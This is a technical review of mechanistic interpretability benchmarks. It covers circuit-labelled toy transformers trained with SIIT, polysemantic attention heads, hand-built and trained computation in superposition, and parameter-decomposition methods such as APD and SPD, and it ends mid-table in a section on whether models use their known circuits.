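Without using task labels, the clustering separated mixtures of two to four tasks into clusters that each contained prompts from only one task, in all three models. For GPT-2 small, it produced four clusters of indirect-object prompts and three of sequence prompts. The sequence circuits were highly faithful on sequences and scored near zero on almost all indirect-object prompts, and the reverse held for the indirect-object circuits. When the prompts were divided at random, every group contained both tasks and every circuit was faithful to both.

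The two tasks produced seven clusters, some of which match versions of a task, such as prompts with three names instead of two. Different versions may use different mechanisms. The paper compared 136 pairs of versions of the same task. In 43 pairs each version's circuit worked on the other version, in 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the eighth box's own circuit scored 0.93.

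The clustering separated versions less successfully than it separated tasks. For the 7 pairs in which neither circuit transferred, it put the two versions in different clusters, and between 87% and 100% of prompts were in a cluster dominated by one version. But only four of these pairs had circuits that clearly covered different versions, a fifth showed this more weakly, and random groups produced a similar boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. The experimenters also had to supply the number of clusters, because the automatic rule produced too many, typically ten for two or three versions.

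In the invented model with a shared MLP, grouping the prompts correctly would fix the first error. The search would return A's three components for one group and B's for the other, so precision would rise from 3/5 to 1. Both circuits would still contain MLP 0, and grouping wouldn't help the researcher learn what it does for each task. Grouping also works only if the model uses mainly one mechanism for each prompt, so it can't separate two mechanisms that always run together.

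### Where a head looks and what it moves

Attention heads raise a further difficulty, because a head has to decide where to read as well as what to write. For the token at position i, a head computes

a_ij = softmax over j of (W_Q x_i · W_K x_j / √d)

output_i = Σ over j of a_ij · W_O W_V x_j

Here x_i is the residual stream at position i, d is the number of dimensions inside the head, and the W's are learned matrices. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. W_Q and W_K form the query-key (QK) part, which determines how much each position reads from each other position. W_V and W_O form the output-value (OV) part, which determines what the head copies from a position and where in the residual stream it writes the result.

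An MLP can compute several values for the same token and pass them all on. A head has only one set of weights for each position, so everything it moves there comes from the same mixture of tokens. Take two of the tasks that Anders and Garriga-Alonso merged. The bracket balancer needs a head that averages all the tokens so far, while the duplicate remover needs one that reads the previous token. At the fourth token of a string, and ignoring the markers at the start, these needs conflict:

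| Position | Weight for brackets | Weight for letters | Halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 | 5/8 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |

A head with the halfway pattern would give each task a blend. In a toy model, a later MLP might be able to undo the blend. For instance, if brackets count as +1 and −1, the blended value is positive exactly when the third token is an opening bracket. Heads in language models move much richer content, which would be far harder to separate.

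Each string belongs to one task and starts with that task's ID, so the head can average when the ID is 0 and read the previous token when it is 1. A first-layer head can't do this, because its attention score for a pair of positions depends only on those positions and their tokens. For example, "( (" and "a a" are both encoded as token 2 twice, so a first-layer head gives them the same attention scores.

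By the second layer, a shared head can use the task ID, t, to switch between averaging over tokens and attending to the previous one. A head in the first layer copies t to every position, and the MLP there combines t with the token's position to produce a signal for attending one token back, which is on only when t = 1. The shared head in the second layer then gives the previous token a score of 20t and every other token a score of 0. If t = 0, all the scores are equal and the head averages. If t = 1, the previous token gets e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as much weight as any other.

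The OV part applies the same matrices in both tasks, whatever the head reads, so the tasks must either use the same copied value or use values in different dimensions of the output.

### Heads with several jobs

Language models contain heads whose function changes in this way without a task ID. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes one in Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier research found that this head helps compute the length of a line of text by attending from one line break to a previous one. On ordinary text, when the tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", the head attends from the second part to the first. It also links the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

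To check that the head handles these cases differently, Luger and colleagues collected its queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs with the largest outputs. In all three sets, the three behaviours formed separate clusters. The researchers treat the clusters as a source of hypotheses, because clusters that are easy to see may not affect the attention scores. Even for the behaviour they understood best, they unexpectedly found that the head attends strongly for the years 1000 to 1986 but not for later years.

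Another example is head 4 in layer 1 of a small transformer with four attention layers and no MLPs. In one part of a piece of code, the head attends to the last few tokens. In another part, it acts as an induction head, which finds an earlier copy of the current token and attends to the token after it. At some line breaks, it attends to an earlier line with deeper indentation. The current token alone does not determine which of these the head does.

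Experimenters wrote prompts for each behaviour and forced the head to attend only to the start of the text, at one position at a time. At the position where the behaviour should occur, the effect on the model's top prediction was large:

| Behaviour | Right, normal run | Right, head's attention ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% |
| Deeper indentation | 100% | 4% |
| Previous tokens | 100% | 80% |

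At other positions in the same prompts, the ablation made little difference. Ablating a head one position at a time can therefore separate jobs that ablating it everywhere would lump together, provided they occur at different positions. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) still list polysemantic heads among the problems that complicate ablation studies.

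Heads like these seem to be common. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to examine every head in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% of them have several unrelated roles. But counting roles is partly a matter of judgement. Luger and colleagues also studied a head that picks out the right answer to multiple-choice questions. On other text, it attends to whatever the model has marked as relevant and copies it, such as a sentiment label or something from a dialogue. The features involved differ completely between cases. The researchers' best guess is that the head has one general job, but they are not convinced, because they have no description precise enough to test on every example.

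A polysemantic neuron writes along a single direction, so its output alone doesn't determine which of its meanings applies. In the two-neuron example, n₁ is ambiguous for task B without n₂. A polysemantic head writes in many dimensions (64 per head in GPT-2 small) and can use a different direction for each job, so a later component can distinguish the jobs from that head's output alone. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head, unlike a neuron, can be polysemantic without superposition. They use "superposition" loosely, since the two-neuron example has no more features than neurons, but the difference between heads and neurons holds under either definition.

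### Jobs spread over several heads

Conversely, several heads can share one job. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this attention superposition in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They suppose that an attention layer contains many simple units, each of which moves one kind of information between certain tokens. A unit may be spread over several heads, and a head may contain parts of several units. If so, a benchmark that labels whole heads would be labelling the wrong objects.

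In one toy model, two heads carry out five known units, which shows that a head can be involved in more than one. But toy models have also misled researchers. An early one seemed to need more heads than it had, but two heads could in fact do the whole task, with one copying tokens and the other suppressing copying.

The evidence from language models is suggestive. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained replacement attention layers whose features can each draw on the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They treat this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. He et al. found that about a quarter of their learned units were spread over several heads.

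Luger and colleagues, writing a year later, say they know of no confirmed example in a real language model. They would accept as an example a behaviour that makes no sense in any one head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. One of the units that He and colleagues describe, which predicts a repeat of the word "you", doesn't meet this standard. It is split almost equally between two heads, but each is recognisably an induction head by itself.

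### Methods that split heads

Researchers have developed several ways to break an attention layer into smaller pieces than heads. They differ mainly in how they handle the attention pattern:

| Method | Pieces it learns | Attention pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on attention outputs | Directions in the layer's output | Left as it is |
| Multitoken transcoder (Jermyn and colleagues) | Features that each move one direction | A fixed mixture of the original heads' patterns for each feature |
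| Low-rank sparse attention (He and colleagues) | Thousands of small heads that each write one direction | Learned afresh, with groups of small heads sharing a QK part |
| Parameter decomposition | Simple pieces of the weight matrices | Computed from pieces of the original QK weights |

The method of He and colleagues replaces the 12 heads in each layer of the language model Pythia-160M with about 6,000 small ones, of which 64 are active for any token. With it, they found groups of small heads in Llama-3.1-8B that divide up arithmetic. For "36 + 62 =", one responds when the first number is between 27 and 43, another when that number's last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and a third when the last digit is 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

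Parameter decomposition works on weights instead of activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices that each read one direction and write one direction. They train these pieces to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. Removing the unneeded pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, must also leave the output unchanged, and the method tests this by searching for the combinations that change it most. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the pieces in attention layers typically spanned several heads.

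This requirement applies to shared components such as the two-neuron MLP, where a piece that carried f_A into both neurons would be unneeded whenever f_A is zero, and removing it would affect both neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that such methods have recovered known mechanisms in toy models where the mechanisms don't correspond to individual neurons or heads. Those toy models are a kind of known-circuit benchmark, although much simpler than a single transformer trained on several tasks.

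The first three methods in the table all learn pieces that each write a single direction. Luger and colleagues note that this suits a head whose jobs write to different places, but that it will break up a job that needs many directions, such as copying whichever word comes next. A benchmark scored on finding one piece per job would penalize these methods for finding twenty, even if the twenty together did the job correctly.

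### What a benchmark with shared heads would need

Anders and Garriga-Alonso gave no reason for leaving attention heads unshared. They listed as open questions whether one head can do several completely unrelated tasks and, if so, how many. The Haiku head suggests that one head can do several, at least when the text determines which task it should do.

Their training procedure requires a shared component to carry every task's values on every string, which would make a head that switches jobs difficult to produce. On a letter string, such a head brings the previous letter and doesn't compute the average that the bracket balancer would need. If training then swapped its output into a bracket string, the transformer's answer would often be wrong, and the loss would push the head back towards a blended pattern.

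One solution is to swap the shared head only between strings of the same task. Anders and Garriga-Alonso rejected that rule because it would leave the task-ID head untrained, but the rule could apply to the shared head alone, while the task-ID head could still be swapped between tasks. The shared head would also have to be in the second layer or later, with an MLP between it and the task-ID head.

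The labels would also need to specify where each head attends, because swapping a head's output controls only what the head outputs. A head could get the previous letter by attending to the previous position, or by attending to another position to which an earlier head had already copied that letter. To make the attention pattern part of the known answer, the builders could add a penalty on attention patterns, as Weiss and colleagues did.

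They could check the result by keeping the string fixed and changing only the output of the task-ID head. The shared head should then switch from spreading its attention evenly to attending to the previous token.

Such a head would allow an experiment that Luger and colleagues have asked for: splitting a polysemantic head into several heads that each do one job and together reproduce the original. For the two tasks here, the correct split is one head that averages and one that attends to the previous position. Attention weights always sum to 1, so neither head can switch off when the other is needed. Each would have to attend to something harmless instead, such as a start marker from which it copies nothing. A method that found this arrangement would have recovered more than the original program contains.

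## Can overlap be written by hand or forced by a shortage of neurons?

SIIT can force two circuits into one MLP, but it doesn't determine how they share its neurons. Researchers can make computations share neurons more directly by writing the weights by hand, so that a formula fixes what every neuron does for every circuit. They can also train a network that has fewer neurons than functions to compute, and hope that it learns to share them. Both methods aim for computation in superposition, where a network performs more separate computations than would fit if each had its own neurons. This is possible because any one input needs only a few of the computations.

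### Packing small networks into a large one

In 2024, Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel worked out how to compress many small networks into a large one. In simplified form, the small networks are T circuits, each an MLP with d neurons per layer, and the large network is an MLP with D neurons per layer. If every circuit had its own neurons, D/d circuits would fit. To fit more, the construction copies each circuit neuron onto several neurons of the large network, which other circuits also use, and averages the copies to get the circuit neuron's value.

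Suppose each circuit neuron has six copies, and one circuit should be inactive. If one copy of a neuron in that circuit also serves an active circuit and has the value 1, the average of the six copies is 1/6 instead of 0. Such errors stay small as long as few circuits are active at once and no two circuits share many neurons.

The large network's weights from one layer to the next are a sum over all the circuits:

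W = Σ over t of E_t · w_t · U_t

Here U_t reads circuit t's values by averaging over the copies, w_t holds the circuit's own weights, and E_t writes the results onto the copies in the next layer.

Bushnaq and Mendel concluded that the number of circuits can grow with the number of weights in the large network, not just its number of neurons. If few circuits are active at once, the network can hold about D²/d² circuits instead of D/d, ignoring logarithmic factors. No construction could fit many more, because the large network's weights have to encode the weights of all the small ones.

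### The error in the first version

Linda Linsefors checked the calculation. She got the same amount of noise for one layer but far more for several, because an inactive circuit's weights remain in the sum even when its activations are zero. With z active circuits, the noise builds up like this:

1. In the first layer, active circuits leak into inactive ones that share neurons with them. On average, a fraction d/D of one circuit's squared signal leaks into another. An inactive circuit therefore has noise of size √(zd/D) where it should have 0.
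2. In the next layer, the weights of all T circuits act on this noise, and some of the result lands on the active circuits. Adding up T contributions gives noise of size √(T · d/D · zd/D) = √(zT) · d/D.
3. If nothing stops it, every further layer multiplies the noise by about √(Td/D). This factor is above 1 whenever there are too many circuits to have separate neurons, so the noise soon drowns the signal.

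Linsefors and Bushnaq published a corrected version in June 2025 that prevents the runaway growth. It requires an inactive circuit to output exactly zero even when its input is slightly noisy. ReLU neurons make this possible because they output zero for any negative input. Noise then passes almost only through neurons that an active circuit is using, so the squared error on active circuits grows linearly with the number of layers instead of exponentially.

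A weaker form of the capacity estimate still holds. For every circuit to work on every input, T can be at most about D²/(z²d²), again ignoring logarithms. With D = 1,000, d = 4 and one active circuit, this limit is 62,500 circuits, compared with 250 if each has its own neurons. But at 62,500 circuits, the noise from the second step would be as large as the signal, since √62,500 · 4/1,000 = 1. Keeping that noise to a tenth of the signal limits T to 625.

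Storing features takes far fewer neurons than computing with them, because the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap for certain families of Boolean tasks, where a network that can compute every task in the family has to be wider than a layer that only stores the answers. Anders and Garriga-Alonso's assumption of exponential growth in a shared MLP therefore applies to the number of features it can store, but probably not to the number of tasks it can compute.

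### Hand-coded rotations

To test the corrected construction, Linsefors and Bushnaq wrote the weights of an actual network. They first planned to use circuits that rotate a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle. But rotating a slightly noisy zero gives another slightly noisy zero, so such a circuit is never silent. They therefore gave each circuit an on-indicator α, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if it isn't, and made the rotation depend on it. Every layer also cleans up the indicator:

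new α = ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5)

This turns anything below 0.25 into 0 and anything above 0.75 into 1. Each circuit needs four neurons per layer, two for the vector and two for the indicator.

The main network had 1,000 neurons per layer and 557 circuits, a little over twice as many as would fit without sharing neurons. Each circuit neuron had six copies, so a neuron in the main network served about 13 circuits on average.

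The network was supposed to carry out five rotations in a row. Linsefors and Bushnaq compared each circuit with a trivial guess that ignores the input. With one active circuit, the average circuit beat this guess for the first four rotations, and with more than one active, it did so for the first three. The worst circuits failed sooner. All 557 circuits beat the guess for the first two rotations when one circuit was active, and for the first rotation when two were. With three active, at least one circuit did not beat the guess at the first rotation.

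The step function helps explain why a second active circuit does so much harm. If an inactive circuit shares neurons with one active circuit, its indicator is about 1/6, and the next layer resets it to 0. If it shares neurons with two active circuits, the indicator is about 1/3, which is too high for the next layer to reset. With 557 circuits, around ten inactive ones should share neurons with both active circuits whenever two are active. Neurons that should be off then switch on and let more noise through, which switches on more neurons. Linsefors and Bushnaq call this a seizure. Their error formulas were mostly accurate until it began, but underestimated the error afterwards.

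The experimenters put the workable range at about T(d/D)² < 0.004. For this network, the limit is 250 circuits, the same number that would fit with no sharing. If the same limit held for a network with 10,000 neurons per layer, it would allow 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as would fit separately. Heavy overlap is therefore mathematically possible, but mainly in networks much wider than the toy models researchers use as benchmarks.

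### Blocks instead of overlapping copies

Gibson found a way to avoid the noise altogether, for the case where exactly one circuit is active. The construction divides the D neurons of each layer into D/d blocks of d neurons, and each circuit belongs to an ordered pair of blocks (i, j). It works as follows:

1. The input goes into block i, together with codes that name i and j.
2. The code for j gives every other block a large negative bias, so only block j can be active in the next layer. The weights from block i to block j carry out the circuit's first layer.
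3. The result goes back from block j to block i, through weights that carry out the circuit's second layer, and so on.

Since every pair of blocks has its own weights, there is room for D²/d² circuits. With D = 1,024 and d = 8, there are 128 blocks and 16,384 circuits. The codes need another 135 neurons, for a total of 1,159, which would be enough for only 144 circuits that share no neurons. Gibson tested 16,384 random circuits in an earlier version with 1,280 neurons, but those circuits had only one layer.

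Each neuron in a block is part of 255 circuits, but no two use it at once, and a code in the input identifies the circuit that is using it. A researcher could therefore separate the circuits by grouping inputs by code, without splitting any neuron's value into contributions from different circuits. The rotation network is a harder test because one neuron's value can be the sum of signals from two active circuits.

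### Squeezing 100 functions into 50 neurons

The other approach is to give a network too few neurons and let training determine how they are shared. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) uses a network of this kind to test a new interpretability method. The network receives 100 numbers between −1 and 1, most of them zero on any given input, and must return x + ReLU(x) for each. A residual connection supplies the x, and a single MLP with 50 neurons has to supply the 100 ReLU functions. Each number enters the 1,000-dimensional residual stream along its own fixed random direction, and the model reads the answer back along the same direction.

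The obvious solution gives one neuron each to 50 of the functions and ignores the other 50. Its mean squared error per function is 0.083, counting only inputs on which that function's number is active. The trained network did better and used several neurons for each function, so it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" instead of computation in superposition because they suspected that the network depended less on sparse inputs than superposition should, but they couldn't settle the question.

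The method that they were testing, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), writes the network's weights θ as a sum of components P_1, P_2 and so on, each of which should be one mechanism. It trains the components with three losses:

- The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between θ and the sum of all the components.
- For the minimality loss, APD estimates from gradients how much each component matters for the current input, then runs the network with only the top few. Their output should match the original network's.
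- The simplicity loss pushes each component towards matrices of low rank, so that it reads and writes few directions in few layers.

Bushnaq and colleagues, who later decomposed a language model, argue for splitting weights instead of activations because a trained replacement for part of a network, such as a transcoder, can perform computations that the original architecture could not. Any combination of weight components, by contrast, is a possible set of weights for the original network.

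APD was slow and worked only for a narrow range of settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduces its successor, SPD, which splits each weight matrix into the same one-direction pieces as the later language-model work. For every input, a small learned function gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1 and requires the network's output to stay the same, while a penalty keeps g low. If g is 0.95, for instance, shrinking the piece by up to 5% should not change the output.

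### What the two methods recovered

The clearest test used an older toy model that stores features in superposition without computing anything new from them. Its weight matrix W compresses a list of features into fewer dimensions, and the model then uses the same matrix to reconstruct the list. When only one feature is active, only one column of W matters, so the correct decomposition has one component per column. The table shows how well the recovered components matched those columns. Each pair gives the average cosine similarity, then the component's length divided by the column's length, and both would be 1 for a perfect match.

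| Model | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |

SPD and APD both found the right directions, but APD's components were 7% to 11% too short. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey also inserted an identity matrix in the middle of the smaller model. A dictionary of activations could keep splitting this step into finer features as the dictionary grew. SPD found the correct number of pieces, two for the two-dimensional identity matrix and five for W. APD failed on this model.

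In the compressed-computation model, APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. Braun and colleagues then removed half of the components at random. The output hardly changed unless the removed half included components that the current input needed, in which case the error rose sharply. Some components also partly computed a second function. SPD likewise split the matrix that feeds the 50 neurons into 100 pieces, one per input, and matched the original weights more closely than APD did.

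The methods disagreed about the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream. APD split it into about 100 components, one per function. SPD found 50 pieces that were all active together, which amounts to a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD's answer is right and that a badly chosen setting caused APD's error, but they say they were originally unsure which answer to expect. So there was no known mechanism for this matrix against which to grade either method.

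Both methods tend to leave out a mechanism when another does the same job and is enough on its own, because training rewards explanations that use few components. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reports decomposing a different toy model, built to contain such duplicates, and the decomposition missed many of the attention pieces. In a language model, such a decomposition could miss mechanisms like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small.

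### Was the network computing in superposition?

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, whose analysis first appeared online in 2025, traced the network's low error to a side effect of its architecture. The 100 random directions in the residual stream are nearly at right angles, but not exactly. When the model reads the answer for one number, the residual connection therefore adds small amounts of the others. The MLP has to correct for this, so its real target is

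y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a matrix of small mixing terms. With random directions in 1,000 dimensions, a typical entry is about 0.03 in size.

Bhagat and colleagues trained the MLP on this target directly, so they could change M. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with M went straight back to the obvious solution's error when training continued without it, so M was not just helping training get started. As they made a random M larger, the error fell until the entries were around 0.03, then rose. The directions that the neurons read and wrote lay mostly in a 50-dimensional subspace determined by M. A network computing 100 functions in superposition should have kept its advantage without M.

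How the mixing lowers the error is less clear. Bhagat and colleagues built a network by factorising M. Its error followed a similar pattern as M grew but never got as low as the trained network's. They qualify their explanation with "probably", which seems about right.

The doubts about the mechanism also change what the earlier results mean. A matrix that reads 100 separate inputs can always be split into one piece per input, whatever the neurons do with them afterwards. Because the inputs are sparse, only a few of these pieces are needed at a time. The 100 pieces that APD and SPD found show that all 100 inputs affect the neurons, which isn't the case in the obvious solution, but they don't show that the neurons compute 100 separate ReLU functions. Both methods may have described the weights correctly, but the description the researchers hoped to confirm was probably wrong.

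### A loss that makes sharing worthwhile

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, and M with it, and replaced the mean squared error with the mean fourth power of the error (L⁴ loss). The resulting model had the behaviour that the original model had seemed to show. Heimersheim had also worked on APD and on the paper that questioned APD's test model.

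The fourth power penalizes large errors more than squaring does. Suppose that a network can either get 50 functions exactly right and make an error of 1 on the other 50, or make the same error r on all 100. With squared errors, the second option is better if 100r² is less than 50, which means r must be below 0.71. With fourth powers, r only has to be below 0.84. Linsefors had noticed in her own small experiments that squared error does little to make a network keep different circuits apart.

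Trained with squared error, the new model learned half of the 100 functions and none of the others. It learned all 100 about equally well when the loss used the fourth power of the error instead, and its L⁴ loss was about 28 times lower than that of the obvious solution. Every tested exponent above 2, from 2.5 to 8, spread the error evenly.

They then worked out how the model does it:

1. Each input has a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that it excites with a weight of about 0.34. It slightly inhibits all the others, with a weight of about −0.02. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords.
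2. A positive input switches on its codeword, and the ReLU sets the other neurons to zero. A negative input switches its codeword off and leaves only a faint trace elsewhere.
3. The output matrix recognises the codeword and returns the value at the right position. It is nearly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input matrix, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square.

To check the role of the codewords, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one input onto another input's codeword. In every case, the model's largest output was then at the second input's position. The model's outputs are also systematically too low, at about 0.81 for an input of 1. Because codewords overlap, every active input leaks into the outputs of inactive ones, and a weaker response reduces the leak.

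As a stronger test, they rebuilt the network from the codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. Its loss was 1.13 times the original's. A version with codewords they designed themselves, using five neurons per input and as little overlap as possible, did equally well at 1.12 times. They could only partly explain the variation in individual weights within a codeword, and the output matrix differs slightly from the pseudoinverse.

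*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) also reports a large difference between the losses, in a separate set of 400 small networks. When features outnumber dimensions, a linear readout of one feature always picks up some of the others, and the average interference has a minimum. Networks trained with the fourth power of the error came within 0.02% of this minimum, while those trained with squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum. Random directions come equally close to the minimum, so low interference doesn't mean that training has found a special arrangement. This fits the finding that designed codewords work about as well as the trained network's own.

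The trained code looks much like the hand-written one, in which each circuit neuron had six copies. However, the trained model has only one layer, and the noise that returns through the weights of inactive circuits appears only from the second layer on. It is unclear whether training a deeper model would suppress that noise, as Linsefors and Bushnaq did by hand.

### How these models compare with SIIT

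| | Hand-written circuits | Shortage of neurons, L⁴ loss | SIIT with a shared MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is known | Every weight | Each neuron's codewords, worked out after training | Which component carries which value |
| Weights | Set by formula | Trained freely, one layer | Trained to follow a program, whole transformer |
| Tasks so far | Conditional rotations, random small networks | 100 copies of ReLU | Short programs with several steps |

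Hand-written circuits provide the most detailed ground truth. A benchmark could use them to check whether a method assigns each neuron to the right 13 circuits, which isn't possible with SIIT's labels. But as with Tracr, the weights have regularities that no trained network has. Heavy overlap may also be unrealistic. In early work on models such as GPT-2 small, Bushnaq rarely found more simple circuit pieces than there are neurons in a layer, which is far below the theoretical limit.

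The L⁴ model's weights are more natural, but its builders discovered its mechanism by interpreting the network rather than choosing it, as researchers did with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Such interpretations can be wrong, as the compressed-computation model shows. The evidence is much better for the L⁴ model, since a network rebuilt from the explanation performs almost as well as the original. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use the model as a reference for APD, SPD and other methods. It would be a fair test of whether a method finds the codewords, but a poor test of the remaining details, which nobody can explain yet.

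Neither approach has produced anything like the bracket balancer, where one step depends on the result of another and attention has to move information between positions. The ReLU functions are all alike and independent of each other. The hand-written construction can in principle hold any small MLP that tolerates noise, including one that implements an algorithm, but the circuits in the rotation test only repeat one operation. Of the three methods, only SIIT has put multi-step programs into a transformer.

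Benchmark designers using SIIT could also force overlap by giving a shared MLP fewer neurons than it has values to carry. The values could not all have their own neurons, and a model that ignored half of the values, as the one trained with squared error did, would fail SIIT's accuracy checks. But for the bracket and letter tasks, the MLP would have to be tiny.

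## How do we know that the model uses the known circuit?

A benchmark can grade interpretability methods only if its known circuit is the one the model uses. For SIIT models, the main evidence is that training aims for 100% accuracy on two tests, one that swaps activations inside the known circuit and one that swaps them outside it. This is good evidence, but it supports a narrower claim than "the model runs this algorithm".

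### What two perfect scores establish

Perfect scores mean that the transformer's answers match the program's on every swap inside the circuit, and that swapping an unused component never changes the transformer's answers. Both scores are based on swapping whole components on inputs from the task and comparing the top answers.

The model may behave differently on inputs unlike those it was trained on. For example, a head that does nothing on short strings of a, b and c might respond to a longer string or a new letter. No part of the loss constrained the model's behaviour on such strings.

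Many swaps on the task's own inputs are uninformative because they shouldn't change the output. For the bracket balancer, swapping the "never below zero" result between random strings should change the verdict only about 6% of the time. If a model made all its mistakes on those swaps, an overall accuracy of 99.9% would mean an error rate of about 1.7% on them.

The scores also don't measure how a component computes its output. A head can produce the right value through where it attends, what it copies, or both, and Gupta and colleagues don't constrain which. An MLP that should output a + b may output a and b separately, as in the addition example. This matters most for benchmarks that grade explanations. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* uses the correspondence to match each trained component to a RASP variable and treats that variable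 as the component's role, although another component may do some of the arithmetic.

### Constant contributions

Gupta and colleagues also tested their 16 main RASP models with ablations not used in training. The table shows seven of these models. An "effect" is the share of inputs on which ablating one component changes the answer. The last two columns give the accuracy after ablating all the unused components together.

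| Task | Largest effect of one unused component, mean ablation | Same, zero ablation | Accuracy, all unused mean-ablated | Accuracy, all unused zero-ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of x's | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0% | 13% |
| Share of opening minus closing brackets | 0.00 | 1.00 | 53% | 25% |
| Label tokens as rare or common | 0.01 | 0.11 | 95% | 91% |
| Remove consecutive duplicates | 0.00 | 0.07 | 83% | 53% |
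| Extract unique tokens | 0.04 | 0.11 | 89% | 54% |
| Copy the input unchanged | 0.01 | 0.00 | 63% | 63% |
| Classify tokens by emoji | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |

Mean-ablating unused components one at a time has little effect, but in eight of the 16 models, at least one of them matters under zero ablation. In the model that subtracts the share of closing brackets from the share of opening ones, zero-ablating the median unused component changed 75% of the answers.

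Gupta and colleagues offer two explanations. The circuits may be "not entirely true", or zero ablation may be unreliable, as many researchers already believe.

A language model that wasn't trained to follow a circuit shows the same pattern. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter for multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically within 0.12 of an average with a magnitude of about 2.5. The model needed this nearly constant input, but it held no information about which city was the right answer.

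Zero ablation can also miss components that matter. In InterpBench's spam-detection model, swapping a circuit component always changed the answer, but setting one to zero never did.

So the zero-ablation result alone is weak evidence against the labels. Most of the unused components with large effects had small outputs that varied little, which is consistent with them supplying constants. A few did not fit this explanation, including the last MLP in a model that counts words by length, and Gupta and colleagues do not yet understand what these do. The labels also depend on how the circuit is defined. In the 3x + 2 example, an unused node can supply the 2 on every input. A method that reports this node has found part of the arithmetic, but the benchmark would count the node as an error.

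The joint ablations are harder to explain with constant components. If the unused components were constant, replacing them all with their averages would change nothing, at least if each token position had its own average. But the median accuracy of the 14 classification models fell to about 90%, and the accuracy of the model that copies its input fell to 63%. Gupta and colleagues point out that ablating many components at once can push a network into states that never occur in normal use, and that ordinary networks have this problem too. That may well be part of the reason, but it could only happen if the components' outputs varied.

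The 0% for counting x's is partly due to strict marking, since a numerical answer has to be within 0.05 of the original. Accuracy rises to 84% with a tolerance of 0.25 and to 99% with a tolerance of 0.5. But the right answer is always between 0 and 1, so a model that always answered 0.5 would score 100% with the 0.5 tolerance.

These labels are still much cleaner than those for circuits found by hand. In GPT-2 small, Gupta and colleagues measured an average effect of 0.028 for components inside the published indirect-object circuit and 0.009 for those outside it. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it.

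### Tasks that a lookup table can do

A circuit can also be correct without being a useful test. Among other complaints about the early InterpBench models, Anders and Garriga-Alonso said that some tasks did not work as intended and others were "pure memorization". They did not say which were which, but the five tasks they considered most robust are the first five in the table.

The task descriptions suggest that "memorisation" here means storing an answer for each token. At least six of the 16 tasks, such as reversing a word or deciding whether its length is odd, treat each token separately. The vocabulary is small, so an MLP can store all the answers, as Tracr's lookup tables do. In that case, the label "this MLP does the task" may be true, but the MLP contains no algorithm to find.

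Two of the five robust tasks, counting x's and comparing brackets, also have the lowest accuracies after joint mean ablation. Both have numerical answers, so the strict marking partly explains their low accuracies.

### Components that back each other up

Anders and Garriga-Alonso suspected that unused heads could compensate for each other if training swapped only one of them at a time. They imagined a circuit head and two unused heads that all compute the same thing, and a later MLP that compares their outputs and ignores any one that differs from the other two.

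A simple majority vote would not survive training. Swapping the circuit's own head is supposed to change the answer, but the two unused heads would outvote it, and the IIT loss would rise. A more elaborate scheme could survive. Suppose that two circuit heads in the same layer carry the values u and v, and that two unused heads each carry a copy of both. The later MLP follows the circuit unless the two copies agree with each other and contradict the circuit on both values. If the source input differs from the base in both u and v, the swaps work out as follows:

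| Heads swapped | Do the copies agree? | Where they contradict the circuit | MLP follows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | nowhere | circuit | right |
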